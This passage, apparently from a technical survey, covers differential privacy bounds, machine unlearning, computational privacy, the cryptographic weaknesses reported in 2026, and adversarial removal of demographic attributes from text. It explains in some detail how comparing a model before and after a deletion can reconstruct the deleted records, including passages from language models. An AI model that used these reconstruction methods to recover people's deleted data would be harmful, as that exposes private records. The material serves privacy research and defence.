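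One response is to keep the algorithm and its noise, and to work out what the guarantee implies for an adversary with a particular goal. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, assume that the adversary knows every record except one and has some idea of what the missing record might contain. They prove that

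success rate ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the success rate without the release, and f(α) is the lowest rate of misses that any membership test can achieve with a false alarm rate of α. The same formula covers picking a person out of the data, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a whole record. It gives tighter limits because it uses the entire curve f instead of a single pair of ε and δ. For the state-level tables of the 2020 census, which have an ε of 10.6, the limit on an adversary's gain over the baseline is more than 99 percentage points with an older method and 52 with this formula. A developer who uses the formula to set the noise can add about 20% less at the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text-classification task.

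Kulynych and colleagues also report a tiny limit on how much an adversary can improve at guessing whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. This is little reassurance to patients, because always answering "no" is already right 99.99% of the time and even perfect knowledge would add only 0.01 percentage points. A fairer test is a secret with 10,000 equally likely values, which a blind guess gets right 0.01% of the time. With Gaussian noise as strong as in the census example, the formula limits the adversary's success rate to about 1%, which is a hundred times the rate for blind guessing but still means that nearly every guess is wrong.

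Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, extend such limits to attacks on many people at once and to guesses that are only approximately right. For a single target and δ = 0, the limit is the one that Bayes' rule gave for the census tables. It depends heavily on how likely a correct guess was beforehand:

| Chance of a correct guess beforehand | Limit for ε = 1 | Limit for ε = 10 |
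|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.027% | 69% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000003% | 0.002% |

This helps explain why attempts to reconstruct whole training examples have failed even against models with an ε in the hundreds or more, although such a guarantee does not protect a yes-or-no secret. But the defender has to estimate the chance of a correct guess beforehand, and will set it too low if the adversary has information the defender does not know about. The proof also requires the targets' records to be independent, and the records of family members rarely are.

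### Adversaries with limited knowledge

*Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2025) changes the definition of privacy itself by assuming an adversary who knows the distribution that produced the records but not the records themselves. It keeps the inequality of differential privacy and still compares two possible values of one person's record, but it treats the other records as random. The adversary's uncertainty about those records can replace some of the added noise. Suppose that each of 10,000 people independently has a certain attribute with probability one half. The number who have it has a standard deviation of 50, so changing one person's record makes little difference to the counts the adversary expects. The office may be able to publish the exact count. Under differential privacy it could not, because an adversary who knew the other 9,999 records could subtract them from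 the count and learn whether the remaining person has the attribute.

An adversary's uncertainty can disappear when they ask several questions. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact numbers of its patients with diabetes and of those with diabetes who are not 52-year-old women from a certain street. Each total may be safe alone, but if only one such woman is a patient, the difference between them reveals whether she has diabetes. Differential privacy handles repeated questions through its privacy budget, whereas the 2025 analysis of statistical privacy covered only single queries.

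*Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2026) presents a method that splits a fixed database at random into separate groups and answers each query from a different group, so subtracting one answer from another no longer isolates a person. Earlier researchers had assumed that the database changes considerably between queries, which is often untrue. Each answer is less precise because it uses fewer records, but in the paper's examples the method allows significantly more queries than differential privacy for the same privacy parameters and loss of precision.

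This answers the objection about repeated queries as long as the hospital controls all the answers and never uses a record twice. The protection still depends on what the adversary knows. The researchers can allow for an adversary who already has some of the records, but the hospital must decide how many, and the adversary may get more after publication. Limited-knowledge definitions are better suited to a service that can stop answering questions than to a model whose weights anyone can download and keep.

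### Certified removal and its price

European and Californian law gives people a right to have their data deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, and also the models derived from it. Retraining a model from scratch on the remaining data satisfies such a demand exactly, but for a large model it can take weeks and cost millions. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper deletions with a nearly identical result. (Removing knowledge of a whole subject, which many training documents may share, is a different task.)

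Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, give a precise definition. Let A be the training algorithm, S the training data, U the records to delete and T(S) some summary statistics that the developer has kept. A deletion algorithm D takes these and outputs a new model. The pair of algorithms achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set W of possible models,

P(D(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W) ≤ e^ε × P(D(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W) + δ

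and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. On the left, the developer trains on everything and then deletes U. On the right, the developer never had U and runs the deletion algorithm with nothing to delete. If ε and δ are small, nobody who examines the resulting model can reliably tell which of these happened, whatever their computing power.

Differential privacy implies this without a deletion step. If training is differentially private, the model trained with a record has nearly the same distribution as the model trained without it, so D can return the old model unchanged. But the developer must add noise in advance to protect every record, and needs more noise to cover several deletions at once.

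Sekhari and colleagues defined deletion capacity as the largest number of records that a developer can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. For n training records and d weights, differential privacy guarantees a capacity of roughly n/√d, while an algorithm that uses the records to be deleted achieves roughly n/d^(1/4). With a million records and 10,000 weights, these capacities are 10,000 and 100,000 deletions respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms.

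The difference comes from how much the noise has to hide. Deleting m of n records shifts the best weights by an amount of order m/n, and a private training algorithm needs enough noise to hide the whole shift. The deletion algorithm estimates the shift from the deleted records' gradients and the curvature of the loss, then adjusts the weights to match. The estimate's error is of order m²/n², so the algorithm needs only enough noise to hide that error. For 1,000 deletions from a million records, m/n is one thousandth and m²/n² is one millionth.

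The result applies to convex losses, which have a single basin and are typical of linear models, but not to neural networks. The developer also has to store about d² numbers to describe the curvature, where d is the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸. Only people who ask for deletion are protected, because the definition permits the model to memorise everyone else's data.

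Since deep networks lack a comparable certificate, some researchers use a test instead. In *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an auditor trains a classifier to distinguish deleted examples from new ones using the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model until the classifier performs poorly. The researchers argue that if a sophisticated attack cannot tell the two apart, it is reasonable to consider the deleted examples' influence gone. This claim is much weaker than certified removal because it covers only the kind of classifier the auditor trained and only an adversary who is limited to querying the model.

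### Comparing the models before and after a deletion

Both the certificate and the test concern only the new model. Suppose the model is the average salary of five employees, $40,000. One of them asks for deletion, and the average of the other four is $35,000. The deletion is perfect, with ε and δ equal to zero. But anyone who saw both averages can calculate that the five salaries total $200,000 and the remaining four total $140,000, so the deleted salary is $60,000. In *Deletion inference, reconstruction, and compliance in machine (un)learning*, Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) use a similar example with sums, and also recover deleted sentences in full from simple language models that count short word sequences.

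Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that the same subtraction works on linear regression. They had first tried membership inference against a single linear model of incomes and did little better than chance, as most experts would have expected of such a simple model. Then they compared the weights before and after a full retraining. Write X for the table of training features, Y for the outcomes, (x, y) for the deleted record, and β⁺ and β⁻ for the old and new weights. With C = XᵀX + λI, where λ is a constant that keeps the weights small, the two models satisfy

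Cβ⁺ = XᵀY

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = XᵀY − xy

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x

The bracketed term is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record, so the left-hand side is a multiple of the deleted features x. Linear models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, so dividing the left-hand side by its entry for that feature gives the other features. The adversary does not know C but can estimate it from public data on similar people. The recovery was nearly perfect for linear regression, and an extended version of the attack produced recognisable copies of deleted photographs from somewhat more complex models.

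An adversary with less access to a model learns less about the deleted data. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied neural networks that a company hosts for paying users. The host, which holds the model's weights from before and after the deletion, could recover what a deleted image looked like. A user who could only send queries to the two versions could learn which class the deleted examples belonged to, because the new version was less confident about that class.

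Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, carried out the comparison on language models. They fine-tuned each model on a set of documents, then went back to the original and fine-tuned it again without a tenth of them. To recover a deleted passage, the adversary gives both versions its opening words and scores each candidate for the next word by

P_new × (P_old / P_new)^w

where w is above 1 and exaggerates the difference between the versions. Suppose that w is 2 and that deletion lowered the probability of one word from 20% to 5%, while another stayed at 40%. The scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the adversary picks the word that the deletion made less likely. The table gives the share of passages whose second half the researchers recovered exactly, given the first half, on two standard collections of test documents:

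| Model and documents | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, MUSE | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, MUSE | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5, TOFU | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Retraining worked against adversaries who had only the new model. Much of the leakage came from the old model, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. But publishing the new model increased the leakage, and for Phi-1.5 on MUSE it more than doubled the number of passages recovered. Having both models helped less when the old one had memorised the documents more thoroughly, because the adversary could then recover more from the old model alone. The attack assumes that the adversary knows half of every passage, which is generous for private letters but realistic for medical records that begin with a name and date of birth in a standard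 format.

Gao and colleagues point out that private training prevents these attacks if its parameters are strong enough. Suppose a developer trains the first model with a privacy loss of ε and δ = 0, then retrains without Jane's record. The new model does not depend on what her record contained, so comparing the two models can change an adversary's odds about the contents by a factor of at most e^ε. The people who stay in the data contribute to both models, so if the developer retrains with the same ε, the limit for them rises to e^(2ε). Each deletion therefore weakens the privacy guarantee for everyone who remains.

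## Encryption, computational privacy and the weaknesses found in 2026

The bound in differential privacy holds however long an adversary computes, but most encrypted messages stay secret only while nobody can do the calculation needed to read them without the key. In exchange, the intended reader gets the exact message, whereas the noise added for differential privacy makes a table inexact for everyone. Some privacy researchers have also assumed that the adversary has limited computing power, hoping to get more accurate statistics.

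### Computational indistinguishability

Cryptographers define this kind of secrecy by comparing two distributions, such as the encryptions of "yes" and the encryptions of "no". The distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient adversary A,

|P(A(X) = 1) − P(A(Y) = 1)| ≤ negl(κ)

Here A reads one sample and outputs 1 or 0, and κ is a security parameter such as the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in κ, for example κ³. The term negl(κ) is a negligible quantity, meaning one that falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in κ once κ is large enough. For example, an adversary with time to guess κ³ keys of κ bits each has a κ³/2^κ chance of finding the right one, which for a 128-bit key is less than one in 10³¹.

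Two distributions can be almost entirely different and still be indistinguishable to an efficient adversary. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. An adversary with unlimited time could list the generator's outputs and tell a generated string from a random one almost without error. An efficient adversary does not have time to make that list, and if the generator is secure, the adversary can do at most negligibly better than chance.

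Nobody has proved that such a generator exists. A proof would show that P differs from NP, the main open problem of complexity theory. Cryptographers therefore rely on hardness assumptions, conjectures that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem.

### Two computational forms of differential privacy

Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Differential Privacy*, proposed two ways to restrict differential privacy to efficient adversaries. The indistinguishability-based form keeps the familiar inequality for a procedure M and any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, but applies it only to what an efficient adversary A can compute:

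P(A(M(D₁)) = 1) ≤ e^ε × P(A(M(D₂)) = 1) + negl(κ)

Without the negligible term, this would be ordinary differential privacy. An adversary could have one particular release written into its code and output 1 only when it sees that release. The comparison takes almost no time, so the inequality would have to hold for each release, and adding up these inequalities would extend the guarantee to every set of releases.

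The simulation-based form requires a second procedure F that satisfies ordinary differential privacy, with M(D) and F(D) computationally indistinguishable for every dataset D. F must exist, but nobody has to run it, and it may be too slow to run in practice.

The simulation-based form implies the other form. F obeys the ordinary inequality, and an efficient adversary's behaviour hardly changes when M replaces F, so M obeys the inequality up to a negligible term. Mironov and colleagues left the converse open, but proved a weaker version in which each pair of datasets may have its own F.

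### What a weaker adversary buys

A statistical office that holds all the data gains little from computational privacy in most known cases. Groce, Katz and Yerukhimovich (2011) showed in *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy* that, for certain tasks that output only a few numbers, including many natural statistics, if a computationally private procedure exists in this setting, so does an ordinary differentially private one. They also ruled out a gain from procedures that use standard tools such as one-way functions and cryptographic hash functions as black boxes.

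Under the simulation-based form, M also has little accuracy advantage over F if an efficient test can check whether a release is accurate enough. If M passes the test, F must pass almost as often, because otherwise the test could be used to tell them apart. The office could then publish the output of F instead and be protected against every adversary. The only possible advantage of M is that it takes the office less computing time, since F may be very slow.

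The gain is large when several parties hold the data and do not trust one another. Suppose two hospitals have each recorded whether the same million people carry an infection, and want to know how many of their records disagree. Without encryption, the first hospital could flip each of its bits with 27% probability, which gives ε = 1, and send the result. The second could correct for the average effect of the flips, but its estimate would have a standard deviation of about 960 people. A trusted third party who saw both lists could achieve the same ε with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people.

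Encryption can replace the third party. Some ciphers let anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and a protocol for honest but curious hospitals could use one as follows:

1. The first hospital encrypts its bits and sends them.
2. For each person, the second hospital takes the encrypted bit b if its own bit is 0, and computes an encryption of 1 − b if its own bit is 1. The total is the encrypted number of disagreements.
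3. It adds random noise to the total, still in encrypted form, and returns it.
4. The first hospital decrypts the noisy total. It adds noise of its own before sharing the number, since the second hospital could subtract the noise from step 3.

Mironov and colleagues used such a cipher to build a protocol whose error does not grow with the number of people. They report that later work proved the gap in accuracy is inherent, so no protocol can close it without a computational assumption. The simulation argument doesn't apply here, because only someone with both lists could run F.

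### A separation for a single curator

*Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) gave the first example of a single curator gaining accuracy in this way. In the example, the curator has a dataset of n bits and must publish a program that outputs 1 on that dataset and 0 on every dataset that differs from it in more than n^0.9 positions.

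An adversary with unlimited time can run the program on every possible dataset until it outputs 1. The dataset that succeeds is close to the true one. If it has ten billion bits, at most 10% are wrong. So no procedure that reliably produces such programs can satisfy ordinary differential privacy with a reasonable ε and δ. But an efficient adversary can try only a tiny fraction of the possible datasets, and may never find one that the program accepts.

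To turn this idea into a proof, the researchers changed the task so that only datasets with a particular hash value count. They also needed three cryptographic assumptions:

- Differing-inputs obfuscation for public-coin samplers scrambles the program's code. If an efficient adversary can tell two scrambled programs apart, it can also find an input on which they differ.
- Laconic collision-resistant keyless hash functions limit how many of the relevant datasets an efficient adversary can find, and so how many useful questions it can put to the program.
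- Non-interactive witness indistinguishable proofs let anyone check quickly that the program is correct, without exposing the details that the curator used to show it.

Some of the assumptions are better supported than others. The proofs exist if some widely believed conjectures hold. The hash functions are modelled on ones in everyday use, such as SHA-2, but nobody has derived their security from a standard assumption. Ghazi and colleagues call the assumptions as a whole strong but plausible.

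If they hold, the two computational definitions also differ. An efficient test can evaluate the published program, so by the earlier argument the procedure cannot satisfy the simulation-based definition. The practical gain is still unclear, because the researchers designed the task for the proof and no statistical office needs it. They hope the same method will work for more natural tasks.

### Pseudorandom noise in the 2020 census

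In practice, differential privacy also depends on cryptography, even when its definition does not. The proofs assume truly random noise, but computers mostly produce pseudorandom noise. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020), in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy*, estimated that the 2020 census would need about 90 terabytes of random data. The underlying data would fit into a few tens of gigabytes, but the system added noise to an enormous number of detailed counts.

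One Census Bureau official suggested lava lamps as a source of randomness, but safety rules at headquarters prohibited them. The Bureau planned instead to use the AES cipher as a pseudorandom generator, seeded with a mix of output from the operating system and from a hardware source in Intel's chips. External reviewers had been uneasy about relying on the hardware alone, which outsiders cannot readily audit. Their concern had precedents, including twelve certified products whose random number generators used a fixed key written into the code.

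A seed of a few hundred bits determines a long stretch of noise. An adversary with unlimited time could try every seed, subtract the noise each one produces, and keep the seed that makes overlapping counts add up. Garfinkel and Leclerc acknowledge that against such an adversary the privacy loss "may be larger than claimed". The official ε therefore describes an ideal system with truly random noise. The simulation-based definition fits the real system well. Here F is the ideal system and M is the same system with AES generating the noise. If the generator is secure, no efficient adversary can tell them apart.

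This is a much smaller concession than the large ε of the 2020 tables, provided that developers use a cryptographic random number generator. Many developers' tools have not supplied one by default. NumPy, a popular scientific library, long used the Mersenne Twister, whose outputs obey linear equations. An adversary who sees enough raw output can solve these equations and predict the rest, so noise from this generator lacks even the computational guarantee.

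### Hardness assumptions that failed in 2026

A hardness assumption can look safe for decades and still be false. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes a machine-checked proof, published by OpenAI in October 2026, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. It held that the worst cases require at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. An algorithm now exists that solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

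That does not by itself break encryption. The exponent can grow more slowly than n and still be huge. A hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would be enough to refute the hypothesis. An adversary could translate the search for a 128-bit AES key into 3-SAT, but the translation needs thousands of variables. With 10,000 variables, the algorithm would take about 2⁷⁵⁰ steps, while trying every key would take 2¹²⁸. RSA never depended on the hypothesis either. Factoring algorithms with slowly growing exponents have existed for decades, which is why RSA keys are 2,048 bits long rather than a few hundred.

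On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. He had learned of it through classified channels, and would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack required a quantum computer. He expected exploitation to remain a matter for national security agencies, not criminals.

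Anthropic (2026) gave more detail in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error will not remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

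The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and gave no estimate of the resources an attack would require. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the affected systems are now practical to break or have only lost some of their safety margin. The British confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but it does not indicate how serious they are.

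Anthropic and OpenAI also stated that the weaknesses "have always existed". This matters because the adversary class "every efficient adversary" includes adversaries whose algorithms nobody has yet invented. If one of the weaknesses permits an efficient attack, the formal claim of security was false from the start, and users were protected only because nobody knew of the attack. The companies have restricted access to their findings, which may prolong that protection, but they point out that other laboratories are doing research too.

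### Secrets that expire

An eavesdropper who can't read an encrypted message today can store it until someone breaks the cipher. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to do this. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's file in early 2027 under a cipher that someone learns to break in 2040. Switching to a better cipher in mid-2027 protects files sent afterwards, but the hospital cannot re-encrypt the eavesdropper's copy. Its claim that outsiders could not read the file stops being true in 2040, when the patient may still have decades to live.

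Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, carry less of this risk. An adversary who learns to forge them in 2040 can't go back and impersonate the hospital in 2027. Valsorda therefore advises engineers to first replace the methods that protect confidentiality, although he considers signatures urgent now too. Martin reports that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but this doesn't protect traffic recorded before the change.

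The protection from truly random noise does not weaken as computers get faster. If the office in Jessie's example publishes "523", the noise is 0 with her record in the data and 1 without it. No algorithm can work out which is true, because the published number is consistent with both.

| What the adversary has stored | What would expose the secret | Could computing alone do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Message under an ordinary cipher | The key | Yes |
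| Message under a random key of equal length, used once | The key | No |
| Table with pseudorandom noise | The seed | Yes, in principle |
| Table with truly random noise | A record of the noise | No |

An office that used pseudorandom noise can destroy the seed after publication so that no one can steal it. But an adversary who can search for the seed needs only the published tables, which the office cannot take back.

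## Demographic attributes in tweets and the adversary used in training

A hiring model should ignore an applicant's gender or race but still use everything else in the application, whereas a cipher hides the whole message from anyone without the key. Deleting the field marked "gender" is not enough when other parts of a CV also predict it. In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains the model alongside a second network that tries to predict the protected attribute, and adjusts the model until the second network fails. A 2018 experiment on tweets showed that the second network's failure is poor evidence that the attribute is gone.

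### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought the method to fairness. Jürgen Schmidhuber had trained networks against a predictor as early as 1991, to make the parts of a representation independent of one another. The usual fairness version has three networks:

1. An encoder h turns the input x into a representation h(x).
2. A task classifier c predicts the label y from h(x), for example whether to shortlist an applicant.
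3. An adversary adv predicts the protected attribute z from h(x).

If L is the log loss, the two sides solve different problems:

adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

encoder and classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ × L(adv(h(x)), z)

The minus sign rewards the encoder for the adversary's mistakes, and λ sets the size of the reward. This is a minimax problem in which the encoder should produce the representation on which the best adversary does as badly as possible. Without the task term, the encoder could achieve this by mapping every input to the same vector. Edwards and Storkey also included a network that reconstructs the input from the representation, so that the representation would stay useful for other tasks. One organisation could then produce fair representations for another to build models on.

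Ideally, the developer would retrain the adversary to its optimum after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey considered this unrealistic and instead alternated small training steps between the adversary and the other networks. They found the balance delicate, because the encoder gets only weak gradients from a very good adversary and uninformative ones from a very poor adversary.

Gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015, combines the two steps. An extra layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradients by −λ on the way back. Suppose that raising one number in the representation increases the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3 and the task loss at a rate of 0.1. With λ = 1, the encoder receives a combined gradient of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for that number. Training moves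 against the gradient, so the number goes up, which raises the adversary's loss about three times as much as the task loss.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on two tasks with no inherent link to demographics: predicting whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. They first deleted the emojis and user names. Their race labels came from a corpus in which race was inferred from an author's location and words, so "race" here largely means African-American or Standard American English. The gender and age labels covered 436 users, whose profiles annotators had checked by hand. Every dataset was balanced, so a constant guess was right 50% of the time.

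The encoder read each tweet word by word and represented it as 300 numbers. In the emoji task, the accuracy of the adversary predicting race soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, but its accuracy reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

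| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

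Adversarial training cut the attacker's advantage over guessing from 0.29 to 0.12 for race in the emoji task, but only from 0.20 to 0.17 for gender.

Rare words may explain why the attackers succeeded. When Elazar and Goldberg repeated the emoji experiment ten times, the tweets whose race label the attackers consistently predicted correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which they were split. A rare word appears only a few times in training, so the encoder has few chances to unlearn the word's association with one group. A failure to generalise from the training tweets is a less likely explanation, because attackers also succeeded on the training tweets themselves.

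In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues tested whether attackers trained on the original collection could predict gender and age in other data. On tweets from that collection by new authors, the attackers were right 53.7% of the time about gender and 53.5% about age. On tweets by 100 other people, accuracy for gender was 52.6%. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, accuracy was within two points of chance, except for age on blogs (55.1%). Attackers trained on representations from ordinary training transferred just as badly. The researchers concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new tweets.

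That is a good reason to distrust the size of the original gender and age results, but Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. Their experiment also assumes that the adversary's labelled examples come from a different sample. An adversary who could label tweets from the new sample could train on them and might find different correlations. The defender faces a similar problem. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that a designer cannot guarantee that a representation leads to equal decisions without access to the population on which others will use it.

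Newer versions of the method still leave race readable. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) puts an additional "scrubber" network between the encoder and the classifier. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared adversarial scrubbing and several other methods on tweets from the same race corpus. They used BERT, a larger pretrained language model, as the encoder and took the best result from several nonlinear attackers. Even the best of the older methods left race 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 in the emoji task. These gaps are not directly comparable with those of 2018, because both the encoder and the attackers were different. (Akbari and colleagues' own method, which minimises a measure of statistical dependence, did better.)

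### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The attacker and the training adversary in the 2018 experiment could use exactly the same set of prediction rules. A rule with 56% accuracy was therefore available to the training adversary, which had not learned it. The adversary was a single network, trained from one random start for a limited number of steps while the encoder kept changing. Each encoder update responds to the adversary's current weights and may do nothing against other rules in the set.

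A small example shows how badly this can go. Let the attribute z be +1 or −1, let the representation be the single number wz, and let the adversary guess the sign of a × wz. The encoder controls w and the adversary controls a. The adversary is always right if a and w have the same sign, and always wrong if they have opposite signs. Under gradient reversal with λ = 1 and very small steps, the two numbers change at the rates

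da/dt = s × w

dw/dt = −s × a

where s is a positive number that depends on the current loss. It follows that a² + w² never changes, so the pair circles around zero for ever. If both numbers start small, the adversary is right about half the time. Yet w is zero only for an instant in each half-turn, and at any other moment a fresh adversary could recover z perfectly.

In the tweet experiment, adversarial training did remove some information, and the adversary's accuracy stayed near 50% instead of swinging between 0% and 100%. But an adversary whose accuracy swings that way can also average 50%, even if no information has been removed. An average of 50% therefore shows only that one optimiser failed, which does not establish that every adversary in a function class would fail.

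### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce the leakage by strengthening the adversary. They used up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of λ up to 5, and groups of up to ten adversaries with different random starts. For race in the emoji task, the attacker's accuracy was 56.0% with 300 units and between 56.2% and 58.1% with the larger adversaries. Raising λ to 3 increased it to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the task classifier did no better than guessing. Training against five adversaries together lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. Stronger settings helped more with gender and age, though no single setting was best in every case and none stopped the leakage.

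*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength to help choose a balance between hiding the attribute and keeping the data useful. A developer would learn more about the leakage this way, but only up to the strongest adversary tried. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that later users may have more powerful models than those used to obscure the data.

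### From one network to every adversary

A failed attack would mean far more if it limited all other attacks. Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*, give conditions under which it does. An auditor fits a two-layer network with k hidden units to n labelled examples of a fixed release. The secret is +1 or −1, and the loss is the squared error, so if both values are equally common, a constant guess of 0 has a loss of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

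any adversary's loss ≥ the network's lowest loss − [C₀√(ln(1/δ)/2n) + C₁/k + C₂/√k]

The left-hand side covers every function, however much computation it requires. The limits on C₀, C₁ and C₂ grow with the Barron constant, which measures how sharply the best possible predictor changes as the release changes. If that predictor is smooth, a modest network can approximate it, so if the network fails, no adversary can do much better. For encrypted data, the best predictor is extremely irregular, and the bound would be useless. The theorem also requires the two groups' representations to cover the same bounded region with smoothly varying densities. A defender can meet this requirement by adding a little noise and cutting off extreme values.

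Diaz and colleagues tested the bound on a release of one number whose average differed slightly between the groups. They used 100,000 examples and 1,000 hidden units, trained more than 500 networks and kept the best. The guaranteed minimum loss was 89% to 97% of that network's loss. The bound is looser in terms of accuracy, because a given loss allows accuracy as high as ½(1 + √(1 − loss)). In the 89% case, the guaranteed loss of about 0.88 rules out only accuracies above 67%, while the best possible adversary is right about 54% of the time.

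Nobody knows the Barron constant for a 300-number representation of tweets. The theorem also depends on the lowest loss that the network could reach on a fixed representation. The training adversary does not provide this loss, because it is still adjusting to a changing encoder. Training a fresh attacker many times gives a closer estimate.

Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020) prove in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* that any adversary without outside information has an error rate of at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)), where H is the conditional entropy of the attribute given the representation. This bound is loose too. When a binary attribute is perfectly hidden, H is 1 bit and every adversary is wrong half the time, but the bound guarantees an error rate of only 19%. It is also hard to apply, because any adversary's expected loss is at least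 H, so a defender who uses the measured loss in place of H may overstate the protection.

### Equal decisions and unreadable attributes

Fairness may not require hiding an attribute from every reader of a representation. If the developer keeps the representation private and releases only decisions, equal treatment in those decisions may be enough. Under demographic parity, the decision is independent of the attribute, so both groups receive "yes" at the same rate. Under equality of odds, both groups receive "yes" at the same rate among people whose true label is "yes", and also among people whose true label is "no".

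In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) give the adversary only the model's output for demographic parity, and add the true label for equality of odds. On a standard income dataset, their model came within 1% of equality of odds. They prove that the goal is met if the adversary reaches the lowest possible loss and still gains nothing from the output. They acknowledge that their proof that training reaches this state relies on assumptions that neural networks mostly violate.

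For yes-or-no decisions, however, an auditor does not need that proof. A single decision allows only four rules for guessing between two groups: always guess the first, always guess the second, guess the first for "yes" and the second for "no", or do the reverse. Given enough data, the auditor can test all four by comparing the groups' rates of "yes". For equality of odds, the auditor makes the same comparison within each true label.

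A shared representation needs a much larger adversary class. Edwards and Storkey show that the gap between two groups' rates of "yes" under any classifier is at most the largest gap any adversary in the class can produce, provided the class contains that classifier. A developer who promises equal decisions must therefore consider every kind of model that others might build on the representation, while one who promises that the attribute is unreadable must consider anyone who might obtain it, whatever their purpose. Either promise covers only the named attribute. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) finds that if a representation is useful for its task, it always leaks some attribute, however the developer trained it.

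An unreadable attribute does not guarantee equality of odds either, although Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it does when the data are balanced. Let the label y and the attribute z be independent signs, and let the representation be their product yz. The product alone gives no information about z. But a classifier that uses it to predict y is always right for the group with z = +1 and always wrong for the group with z = −1. An adversary who sees both the prediction and the true label would detect this disparity.

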